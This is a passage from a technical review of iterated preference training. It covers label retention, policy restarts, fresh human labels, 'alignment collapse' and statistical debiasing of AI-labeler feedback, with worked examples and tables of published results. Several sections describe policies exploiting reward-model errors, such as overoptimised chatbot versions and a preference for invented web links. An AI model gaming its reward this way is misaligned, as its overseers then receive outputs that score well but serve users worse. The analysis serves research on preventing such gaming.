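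DICE therefore tests whether it helps to retain labels from a stronger AI labeler outside the loop. The test is still relevant because such labels don't reflect the policy's latest errors. But they have their own biases, which replay would also preserve. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with people on an average of 66.8% of comparisons across four human-labeled datasets. Like the labeler, the AlpacaEval 2 judge was a GPT-4 model, so the benchmark may favor a policy that keeps training on GPT-4's preferences.

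### Comparing retention methods with a simulated human

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compare retention methods more directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 million parameters, and later 160 million. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, used in place of human labellers, labelled the preferred response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score on it. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

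They compared reward models trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all the comparisons so far, and on a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round. They restarted policy training from the same base policy each time. To see how far each reward model could be trusted, they tracked the gold score as the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, measured in nats, increased.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats, which is severe overoptimisation. By the fourth round, it stayed positive with all three methods. Concatenation gave the highest gold scores, with its clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats. The same ranking had already appeared in the second round. Sampling was only slightly better than using the latest batch, and including each prompt only once in the sample helped a little more. The researchers show these differences as curves and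 don't give a single figure for concatenation's advantage.

That advantage may come more from the number of comparisons than from their age. By round 4, the concatenated set had 4,000 comparisons and the other two had 1,000 each. Wolf and colleagues relate the result to earlier evidence that reward models trained on more data are harder to overoptimize. If mixing in older comparisons were valuable in itself, sampling should have beaten the latest batch by more than it did. They did not test a set of 4,000 new labels in round 4, which would have separated the two explanations. For a developer who already has the old labels, concatenation is worthwhile under either explanation because it adds little compute. Over four rounds, it meant training the reward model on 10,000 comparisons instead of 4,000, which added roughly 900 training steps on a small model, compared with 24,000 steps of policy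 training.

They also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data, by averaging either their scores or their weights. With the 70-million-parameter models, neither did significantly better than using the newest reward model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did almost as well as concatenation by the fourth round. Both methods require the developer to run every old reward model during policy training, so they save little.

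The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method the researchers used. Diminishing returns from additional data may explain part of the plateau. If sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, the second batch removes half of the original error, the third a sixth and the fourth a twelfth.

Every label in this study came from the gold reward model, so the study corresponds to a loop in which people label everything. It shows that such a loop should keep its old labels, but it doesn't test whether 1,000 human labels would still have an effect when diluted by 200,000 from an AI labeler. The gold reward model also applies the same standard in every round, which makes old and new labels more compatible than human ones might be.

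### Restarting from the base policy

Even when earlier preferences are kept in the training data, errors can persist in the policy's weights. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the base policy with continuing from the latest one, and with starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights. Restarting was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. With the same sampled preference data, the restarted policy improved every round. Policies started from the intermediate weights improved steadily on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

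Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much the same with DPO. They gave Qwen3-4B a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated rounds in which the latest model's response was always labeled as preferred to the original model's. The trait usually grew stronger when each round continued from the last model, in some runs until it reached an extreme, but it mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and there the growth ended after the second round. No person or reward model judged quality, so the experiment effectively tests a labeler that always favors the latest policy's responses.

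Restarts help because they stop a fixed labeler's bias from compounding. In the earlier example, where the labeler scores long responses 0.2 points higher, ten continued rounds raised the share of long responses from 50% to 88%. If each round restarted, the bonus would apply only once, and the share would stay at 55%.

Restarts discard real improvements along with errors, so anything worth keeping from earlier rounds has to come back through the data or the reward model. Llama 3's developers combined restarts with retention by fine-tuning from pretrained checkpoints and training the reward model on all their human comparisons. A restart also can't remove a bias that remains in the labeler or in retained AI labels. Wolf and colleagues point out that returning to the base policy also limits how far the policy can improve. As a compromise, *TPMM-DPO* (2026) proposes using a merged model as the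 reference for the next DPO round, and reports more stable training and better final results with noisy labels.

### When old labels go out of date

Chen and colleagues give an argument for why it matters that old comparisons cover responses the policy no longer writes. The DPO loss on a pair can approach zero if the policy just makes the losing response very unlikely. Suppose an old human label marks the bleach answer as worse than the correct one, and the policy stops recommending bleach but now tells people 60% of the time to use boiling water, which also damages wool. No old pair includes the boiling water answer, so the probability of the correct answer can stay at or below 40% however often the developer replays the old pair. This argument probably overstates the problem because it treats every response as separate, whereas a real model might learn from the bleach example to avoid other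 harsh methods. Still, a policy can't be expected to generalize to every new mistake.

Experience at Meta suggests that old human labels become incomplete without necessarily becoming harmful. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot trained partly on comparisons by human annotators. The team retrained the reward model on all the batches of comparisons collected so far. On conversations from the September 2024 batch, its accuracy was 72.5% when that batch was the newest and 74.2% after three more batches, so the newer labels did not conflict with the older ones. But a reward model trained only on older batches did little better than chance on some newer ones. The team attributes the lack of conflict to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant, though it adjusted them after one version overused emojis.

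Prompts can also go out of date. In a live test, Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. Training on the newer prompts led to 10.6% more "engagement depth". Engagement is not the same as quality, but this is one of the few comparisons with real users.

Old labels can become wrong if people's standards change, but ordinary DPO gives them the same weight as current ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) propose multiplying each pair's loss by $\gamma^{a}$ in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, where $a$ is the pair's age and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose people's preferences on some question reverse after round 7 of a loop that collects equal batches of human labels. In round 10, 70% of the retained labels on that question are out of date, so unweighted training still favors the old preference. With $\gamma=0.8$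 per round, the three newest batches get 55% of the weight, which is enough to favor the new preference.

Son and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with simulated changes, such as labeling older pairs with one reward model and newer pairs with another. When the change came late and affected most of the labels, discounting improved accuracy on current preferences by up to 20%. When it affected 70% of the labels or fewer, they report that the two methods performed about equally. Human standards for a good answer seem unlikely to reverse that widely within a few rounds, so a developer probably doesn't need to discount old labels by default. A deliberate change in the annotation guidelines is a stronger reason to discount them, though relabeling or removing the affected pairs would be more precise than discounting all earlier labels.

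Discounting also limits how much the developer can gain from accumulating human labels. With equal batches and independent noise, a discounted average is never more accurate than an ordinary average of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ batches. At $\gamma=0.8$ that is nine batches, so a loop that collects 1,000 human labels a round could never be more accurate than an ordinary average of 9,000 labels. And if preferences changed because people grew used to the model's own style, discounting would give the least weight to the labels that the model had influenced least.

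## Fresh human labels on the current model's outputs

Labels kept from earlier rounds can't correct a mistake that no earlier policy made. Each round of training moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly, including some it overrates. When people compare these new responses, their labels show where the scores were wrong, and the next reward model can learn from them. Annotation data from Anthropic and Meta broadly supports this account, although correct labels don't always remove an error.

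### Why a reward model goes stale

A developer trains the reward model on responses from the policy as it stood at the start of the round. As Wolf and colleagues explain, optimization then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it trained on.

Part of the problem is that picking the top-scoring response favors responses the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model's scores for them have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring response is then overrated by about 1.8 points on average. The reward model would predict that people prefer it to a typical response 85% of the time, when they would choose each one equally often. Training the policy on the top-scoring response then makes that kind of response more common.

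Reward models also tend to make larger errors on responses unlike those in their training data. In the earlier example, the old comparisons covered bleach but not boiling water, so one trained on them might overrate the boiling water answer and push the policy toward it.

Fresh labels fix this directly. Annotators see the boiling water answer next to a better one and reject it, and retraining the reward model on their labels lowers that answer's score. Labeling the policy's own outputs is an efficient way to find the reward model's errors because optimization has already led the policy to the ones that matter. Errors on other responses do no harm as long as the policy never writes them.

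The labels are always slightly out of date, though, because the policy changes again as soon as training resumes. Wolf and colleagues measured this in their simulation, which used a gold reward model in place of human labelers. Over four rounds, the average scores from the trained and gold reward models moved closer together. They also compared the full distributions of scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the mismatch between these distributions grew again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, and it grew fastest in the first round. Fresh labels therefore widen the range of responses that the reward model can score reliably, but the policy can still produce responses outside that range.

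### Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale use of fresh labels, on a 52-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic. The researchers first tested how long a fixed reward model stayed reliable. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two models. The models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to one half of the data. This test misses errors that both reward models share, so it probably understates the problem.

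The researchers attributed the problem to a lack of data about high-scoring responses. To collect some, they had crowdworkers chat with the latest policies and choose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process roughly once a week. Over about five weeks, this produced 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness. They already had 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from a version that generated several replies and showed the one with the highest score.

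The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% from the version that picked its best reply, and 67% from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart. It isn't evidence that the reward model was stale, because it had trained on all three kinds of data.

Bai and colleagues' best evidence for fresh labels is a controlled comparison between two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the initial model, and the other had about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. People supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, which is rare in this literature. But only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies, so we can't tell how much of the gain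 was due to them. They also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of which model produced the outputs.

Even the final reward model significantly overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer the later policies. Much of this gap came from differences in the preceding conversations rather than in the replies being judged. During training, the policy replied to conversations that other models had helped write, but in the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared had written all the earlier replies. A reward model can therefore become outdated when the conversations change, as well as when the replies do.

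Meta adopted a similar schedule for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches that totaled more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. The developers collected new comparisons before each round of tuning because, they write, reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new policy's outputs. They cite earlier research for this claim and don't report accuracy before and after each batch. They also compared their reward model with a more general one trained on public data and saw no sign that their model's scores were diverging from human preferences. They suggest that the regular updates may have helped, but they had no version without updates to compare.

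*Llama 2* helps explain the declining accuracy at Anthropic. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. The helpfulness reward model matched their choice on 80.7% of pairs when they considered one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Over 14 batches, near-ties made up a growing share of the data. Accuracy on new comparisons can therefore fall because the reward model is stale, because the policy's responses have become more alike in quality, or both. Fresh labels can fix staleness, but the reward model learns less from each near-tie, so it matters more which comparisons are labeled.

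### Accuracy before and after each batch

Testing successive reward models on the same comparisons separates these two causes, because the difficulty of the pairs stays fixed. Nie and colleagues did this for Meta's social chatbot, using human preferences collected in two ways. In static annotation, people judged responses at the end of an existing conversation, while in interactive annotation they chatted with the character themselves and judged its responses at each turn. The table shows accuracy on three new batches for the previous reward model ("before") and the one trained on the new batch and all earlier ones ("after").

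| New batch | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Before each update, the reward model's accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from random guessing on static comparisons, and close to 50% on interactive ones. Training on the new batch raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points. Assuming the test pairs were held out of training, as is standard, this is strong evidence that the new labels contained information the old ones lacked.

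The September reward model also lost accuracy abruptly. Its static accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on October's, and was still 57.5% on December's. Adding the October and November batches raised the December figure only to 61.9%.

The reward model kept its accuracy on older batches, so its overall accuracy rose too. On a combined test set covering every batch through December, static accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.6% over the three updates, and interactive accuracy from 57.3% to 65.0%. Much of this increase is the gain already shown in the table, since the combined set includes batches that the earlier reward models had never seen.

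Other things besides the policy changed between batches. Nie and colleagues revised some of the annotation questions as the product developed, and they generated some of the alternative responses by prompting a model to rewrite existing ones. The figures therefore show that a reward model goes out of date quickly in a live product, but they don't show how much of this comes from optimization alone.

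### How correct labels can preserve an error

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure in which retraining on the policy's outputs reinforces the reward model's errors. They attribute it partly to delay, since the policy may have shifted to another error by the time the reward model has corrected the first. More surprisingly, they also attribute it partly to a reward model that is too simple to represent what people want.

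A small example, simpler than those in the paper, shows how this works. Let $x$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose its true quality is $U(x)=6x-x^2$. Quality peaks at 9 for a 300-word answer and then declines. The reward model can only learn a single number $w$, and it scores an answer as $r(x)=wx$. After each small change to the policy, people rate an answer of the current length with no error, and the developer refits the reward model to that rating:

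$$w=\frac{U(x)}{x}=6-x.$$

The policy maximizes $wx-0.1x^2$, where the second term represents the usual penalty on moving too far. Training holds $w$ fixed, so answers get longer as long as $w-0.2x$ is positive. Substituting $w=6-x$ gives $6-1.2x$, which reaches zero at $x=5$. The loop settles on 500-word answers with a true quality of 5, well below the maximum of 9.

At that point, $w=1$ and the reward model correctly gives the answer a score of 5. Every human rating has been correct, and further ratings of 500-word answers will confirm the score. But the reward model still predicts that longer answers are better, even though quality is falling at a rate of 4 points per 100 words.

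Adding older ratings isn't enough in this case. Ratings of answers at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words would give $w\approx1.9$, which would push the policy to write even longer answers. A reward model with an added $x^2$ term could represent true quality exactly, but it would need ratings of answers of different lengths to learn the curve.

The example is less worrying for loops that compare two current responses. If the policy still wrote answers of slightly different lengths, annotators would prefer the shorter ones, and $w$ would become negative. Gauthier and colleagues' version for preference pairs instead compares a current response with one from a fixed reference model. With a 100-word reference answer, the answers in the example settle at about 417 words, which is better than 500 but still too long. Anthropic and Meta had annotators choose between two recent responses, which should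 make this failure less likely.

### Accounting for the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues trace the failure to a missing term in the policy's gradient, the direction in which training changes it. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. The policy's objective $J(\theta,\phi)$ is its average reward minus the penalty for moving too far. If the developer fully retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs, its parameters become a function of the policy, $\phi^*(\theta)$. The chain rule then gives

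$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{standard term}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{influence on the next reward model}}.$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term because it treats the reward model as fixed. In the length example, this term is $w-0.2x$, or $6-1.2x$. The second term is $x\cdot dw/dx=-x$, because longer answers lower the next value of $w$. Their sum is $6-2.2x$, which is zero at about 273 words, where quality is 8.9. The answers are slightly shorter than the ideal 300 words only because of the penalty.

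The proposed correction, foresighted policy optimization, puts an approximation of the second term back. For a response with true quality $U$ and score $r$, it adds a multiple of

$$-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

to the score. The squared gradient measures how strongly training on the response would change its own score. Overrated responses therefore lose reward and underrated ones gain it. In the example, the correction is zero for a 500-word answer, negative for a slightly longer one and positive for a slightly shorter one, so it pushes the policy toward shorter answers.

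Because $U$ is unknown, Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that estimates the error from the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated and may still be.

They argue that a policy that fully accounts for its influence corrects itself. This holds in the length example, but the exact term doesn't guarantee it. That term rewards anything that raises the next reward model's scores for the policy's outputs, which could include a response whose label makes the reward model score other responses too highly. The approximation includes only a response's effect on its own score, so it largely avoids this incentive. Their derivation also assumes that each set of training data has a single best reward model that the developer can find. They checked a mathematical condition behind this assumption at 81 points during training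 in a small neural network, and the condition failed at all of them. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as a more exact one.

### Collapse in toy models and a small language model

The clearest evidence for collapse comes from an artificial task in which the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions. True quality has a maximum of 10 at one target point and falls off around it. The reward model, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on exact measurements of quality. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five new samples, and the reward model kept only the latest 50. The standard policy moved toward the target and then drifted away, but with the correction it reached the target. The results were similar across five random seeds.

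In further runs, enlarging the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the standard loop's collapse. Keeping the latest 500 samples instead of 50 did not reliably prevent it, but keeping every sample, about 20,000 by the end, brought the standard policy close to the target. These results fit the length example, in which the reward model needs enough capacity and varied enough data. Wolf and colleagues found that training on all the old comparisons reduced overoptimisation, and these results give another reason to do so.

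However, the comparison favors the correction, because the version in this experiment used the true quality of every point the policy tried. The standard policy could get that information only through the reward model.

The language-model experiment has the same problem. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt, and the developer's code selected one, trained the policy on it, and updated the reward model with a comparison between it and a reference response. A frozen copy of the original Llama model replaced human labelers and rated responses by the probability it assigned to their words, which is a poor substitute for human preference. The researchers then tested the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with another language model as the judge.

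| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the stand-in's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version used the stand-in's preferences for all eight candidates, while standard training used them only for the selected one. With real annotators, a developer would have to buy several times as many labels, and could then use them to pick the best response directly. The second version is the fairer test because it needs no extra labels, but its advantage was small, with a score of 52.5% when ties count as half a win. Its estimates still had the right sign for about 93% of candidates.

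It is also unclear whether standard training collapsed here. The researchers compared the trained policies only with each other, so the policy from standard training may have been better than the original model. The stand-in favored text that the original model was likely to write, so the correction may have worked partly by keeping the policy close to that model. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the developer could train only the reward model's final layer, which limited how well it could correct itself.

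Alignment collapse is a real possibility, but probably not the usual result of fresh labeling. Wolf and colleagues' trained reward models had about a hundredth as many parameters as the gold reward model, yet overoptimisation decreased over the rounds when they restarted the policy each time. Nie and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and kept all their comparisons, the two conditions that prevented collapse in the toy experiments. The risk seems greatest for a developer who saves money with a small reward model and discards old labels.

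### Errors that fresh labels leave in place

Fresh labels can't correct mistakes that annotators don't notice. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, despite instructions to reward only honest answers. Collecting more such labels every week would strengthen the preference for invented links.

A policy can also exploit the reward model within a single round, before anyone has labeled its new outputs. This happened with version 12 of Meta's social chatbot. A reward model trained on conversations with users scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but for a second one, trained on internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a live test, the share of users who engaged barely changed, while engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized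 too hard, and now try to keep the win rate on the first reward model below 65%. The limit is based on only a few releases, so it may not apply to other systems.

Some flaws don't come from the reward model. When Nie and colleagues removed emojis from everything the reward model saw, the policy still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per response to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Better labels for the reward model wouldn't have fixed this, so they began cleaning up the training prompts as well.

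Fresh data can also cause a policy to lose old skills. One version of Llama 2's chat model was trained only on the best-scoring samples from the version before it and became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers say that adding top samples from all earlier versions solved the problem, but they give no figures.

The responses shown to annotators also need to vary, because annotators can judge only the differences they see. Bai and colleagues worried that optimization would make the policy's responses too similar, so they had crowdworkers chat with several versions at once. Llama 2's developers likewise included the previous version when they collected new comparisons, which also showed them whether the new version had got worse.

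The largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't cover loops that rely mainly on an AI labeler. Anthropic, Meta and the researchers who ran the simulations had people, or a model standing in for them, label essentially every new comparison. When most labels come from an AI labeler, fresh human labels can reveal an error without outweighing it. Suppose people prefer the correct wool rug answer to the boiling water one 90% of the time, but the AI labeler does so only 30% of the time. With 1,000 human labels and 20,000 AI labels spread evenly over such comparisons, the correct answer wins only 33% of them. The human labels would need more than a third of the total weight to reverse that result, unless the developer also used them to correct the AI labels.

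## Using human labels to correct the AI labeler's error

A small set of human labels corrects a biased AI labeler much better when the developer uses it to measure the bias than when the developer mixes it with the AI labels. In the wool rug comparison, people prefer the correct answer 90% of the time and the AI labeler only 30%. Mixing 1,000 human labels with 20,000 AI labels raises that 30% only to 33%. If the AI labeler also labels the 1,000 pairs that people labeled, the developer can see that it picks the correct answer about 60 percentage points less often than people do. Adding those 60 points to the AI labeler's 30% gives the human rate of 90%.

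### Why the correction works

This method is called prediction-powered inference, a name introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). For a simple average, it is identical to a formula that survey statisticians had already published in 1976, as Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*.

Let a label be 1 if the correct answer wins and 0 if it loses. The AI labeler alone labels $N$ pairs, and both it and people label another $n$. Writing $A$ for an AI label and $H$ for a human one, the corrected estimate of how often people prefer the correct answer is

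$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i}_{\text{AI average}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-A_j)}_{\text{average human-minus-AI difference}}.$$

If the $n$ pairs are a random sample from the same source as the other $N$, the AI labels have the same expected value in both sets. The expected estimate is then $E[A]+E[H]-E[A]=E[H]$, the expected human label, so the AI labeler's bias cancels however large it is.

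The two averages come from separate pairs, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\text{Var}(A)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(H-A)}{n}.$$

An estimate from the human labels alone would have variance $\text{Var}(H)/n$. AI labels are cheap, so the developer can make $N$ large and the first term small. The corrected estimate then has lower variance than the human labels alone if $H-A$ varies less than $H$, which requires the AI labeler to match people closely on individual pairs.

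### What 1,000 human labels become worth

Suppose people's labels split evenly between 0 and 1, so $\text{Var}(H)=0.25$, and the AI labeler disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, erring equally often in each direction. The difference $H-A$ is then 1 or −1 on 20% of pairs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20. If the number of AI labels, $N$, is very large, 1,000 human labels combined with them give the same precision as $1{,}000\times0.25/0.20=1{,}250$ human labels alone. If the disagreement rate is 5%, they give the same precision as 5,000. With only 20,000 AI labels, the figures fall to about 1,180 and 4,000.

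Above 25% disagreement, the correction in this example is less accurate than ignoring the AI labeler. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for a gain when $N$ is much larger than $n$: $\text{Var}(A)$ must be less than twice the covariance of $H$ and $A$. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement, avoids most of this risk by multiplying the AI labels by a weight $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. The best weight is the covariance divided by $\text{Var}(A)$, which in this example equals one minus twice the disagreement rate. It shrinks toward zero as the AI labels become uninformative.

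The table gives the value of 1,000 human labels in the same example, with a very large $N$.

| AI labeler disagrees with people on | Plain correction | Correction with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of pairs | 5,000 | 5,260 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 2,780 |
| 20% | 1,250 | 1,560 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1,330 |
| 32% | 780 | 1,150 |
| 37% | 680 | 1,070 |

The 32% row matches the language model described earlier, which agreed with human labels 68% of the time. At that rate, the plain correction would waste about a fifth of the human labels, and even the best weight would add only 15% to their value. The correction always removes the bias, but saves human labels only if the AI labeler is accurate.

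The correction works better when the AI labeler's errors are systematically biased in one direction than when they are balanced. If the 20% of disagreements all favored the same kind of response, the variance of $H-A$ would be 0.16 instead of 0.20, and even the plain correction would make the 1,000 human labels as informative as 1,560.

Disagreement among people also limits the gain. The best possible AI labeler would report the exact share of people who prefer each response in a pair. Individual annotators' labels would still vary around that share, with a variance equal to half the rate at which two annotators disagree. Banerjee and colleagues' two raters disagreed on 20% of comparisons for helpfulness and 40% for summaries. At those rates, even a perfect AI labeler could make 1,000 labels worth only 2,500 for helpfulness and 1,250 for summaries. These limits are rough because the raters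 judged just 50 comparisons per task, but the 5% row in the table is probably unattainable for subjective tasks.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied the tuned correction to samples from 5,360 real preference comparisons and found similarly small gains. AI and human preferences were only weakly correlated in this data. A version that first predicted where the AI labels would match human ones did considerably better.

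Developers can also get more from an AI labeler by keeping its probabilities instead of converting them to hard labels. If 70% of people prefer a response, a hard label of 1 has an average squared error of 0.30 against their individual labels, while a probability of 0.7 has an error of 0.21. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two on three text-classification datasets with three language models. Probabilities reduced the error of the plain correction in all nine comparisons, by 3.4% to 20.8%. On the hate-speech dataset, however, the plain correction was worse than human labels alone for all three models with hard labels, and for two of the three with probabilities.

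### Correcting the DPO loss

For training, a developer needs to correct the loss, which is also an average over pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this in a method they call debiased DPO. Let $m$ be the policy's DPO score for the first response minus its score for the second, and let $\ell(m,z)$ be the DPO loss when the label is $z$, with $z=1$ if the first response wins. With $z$ for the human label and $\hat z$ for the AI one, the debiased loss is

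$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI only}}\ell(m_i,\hat z_i)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{both}}w_j\big[\ell(m_j,z_j)-\ell(m_j,\hat z_j)\big].$$

The weight $w_j$ is 1 if both sets of pairs come from the same source. Otherwise it is the probability that the source of the AI-labeled pairs would write both responses, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labeled pairs would. For example, if the source of the AI-labeled pairs is twice as likely to write each response, the weight is 4. For any fixed policy, the expected value of this loss equals the loss if humans labeled every pair.

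The term in brackets simplifies to $(\hat z_j-z_j)\,m_j$. It is zero when the two labels agree. When people choose the first response and the AI labeler chooses the second, it is $-m_j$, so training raises the first response's score relative to the second's. This term keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas the ordinary DPO loss levels off once the policy clearly favors the winner. A policy that memorized the pairs where the labels disagree could lower the loss without bound, which is a good reason to limit training. Xia and colleagues made only one pass over their data.

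They also propose debiased identity preference optimization, or DIPO, which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula. DIPO directly estimates how often people would prefer the current policy's response to one from a frozen reference policy:

$$\hat P(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde g_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j(\pi)\,(\hat z_j-z_j).$$

Here $\tilde g_i$ is the AI labeler's probability that the policy's new response wins. The weight $w_j(\pi)$ reflects how likely the current policy and the reference policy are to write the responses in the old human-labeled pair. The full formula averages over the two possible orders of that pair. Training maximizes $\hat P(\pi)$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy writes new responses throughout training, but the human labels stay the same.

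### Tests on small language models

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on movie reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, using policies with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The "human" labels came from models, a gold reward model for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks. The researchers deliberately biased each AI labeler toward the first response listed, longer summaries, or text to which the labeler itself assigned high probability. The biased labelers agreed with the "human" labels 63% to 67% of the time.

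For summaries, the researchers varied the human-labeled share of 14,764 pairs from 5% to 30%. The table compares debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, giving the percentage of prompts on which each judge preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

| "Human" share | Mixed labels, Haiku as judge | Debiased, Haiku as judge | Mixed labels, GPT as judge | Debiased, GPT as judge |
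|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 10% | 67.9 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| 20% | 71.8 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% | 72.5 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 74.8 |
| 100% | 81.6 | – | 77.2 | – |

The correction helped at every share of human labels, although the gain at 5% was within the margin of error when GPT was the judge. GPT is the more independent judge, because Haiku also supplied the training labels. With a 20% human share, debiased DPO closed 29% of the gap between mixed labels and all-"human" labels on summaries, 35% on dialogue and 55% on reviews, as judged by the stand-in that supplied the labels. Xia and colleagues say their methods approach the all-"human" results, which is generous given these figures.

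DIPO was less reliable. On summaries with a 20% human share, its win rate was 69.8% with Haiku as the judge, versus 65.6% for the uncorrected version. With GPT as the judge, it was slightly lower than the uncorrected version's, and with a 30% share it was 5 points lower. Adding an extra term based only on the human labels raised the win rates at a 20% share to 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with GPT. But as the researchers acknowledge, the term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the improvement may not come entirely from the human labels.

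The most important missing comparison is with ordinary DPO on the "human" labels alone. The summary labeler disagreed with Haiku on 37% of pairs, and at that rate the plain correction in the earlier example makes 1,000 human labels only as useful as 680 used alone. Training involves much more than estimating an average, so this doesn't prove that the AI labels did more harm than good. But the experiments show only that correcting AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, and a developer also needs to know whether to use them at all.

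### A test with real human labels

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does include that comparison for image generators. Its method, DeDPO, computes the AI-label loss over all $N+n$ pairs and adds the average difference between the human-label and AI-label losses on the $n$ human-labeled pairs. The weights are all 1 because the researchers chose those $n$ pairs at random. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so the score for each image depends on how accurately the model predicts the noise.

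The loss is equivalent to training on every pair with an adjusted label:

$$\hat z+\frac{n+N}{n}(z-\hat z).$$

With 1,250 human labels and 3,750 AI labels, the multiplier is 4, so a pair that the AI labeler marks 0 and people mark 1 gets a label of 4. With 1,000 human labels and 20,000 AI labels, the multiplier would be 21, and a few annotator mistakes could have a large effect. Pham and colleagues reduced the multiplier to 2 by filling half of each training batch with human-labeled pairs, so each of those pairs appeared three times as often as an AI-labeled one.

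The human labels came from Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, two public datasets of people's choices between images. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, supplied the AI labels, which matched the human labels on 83% of pairs in Pick-a-Pic and 93% in HPDv2. The table gives the average PickScore, a reward model's prediction of human preference, for two image generators.

| Training labels | SD1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
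|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
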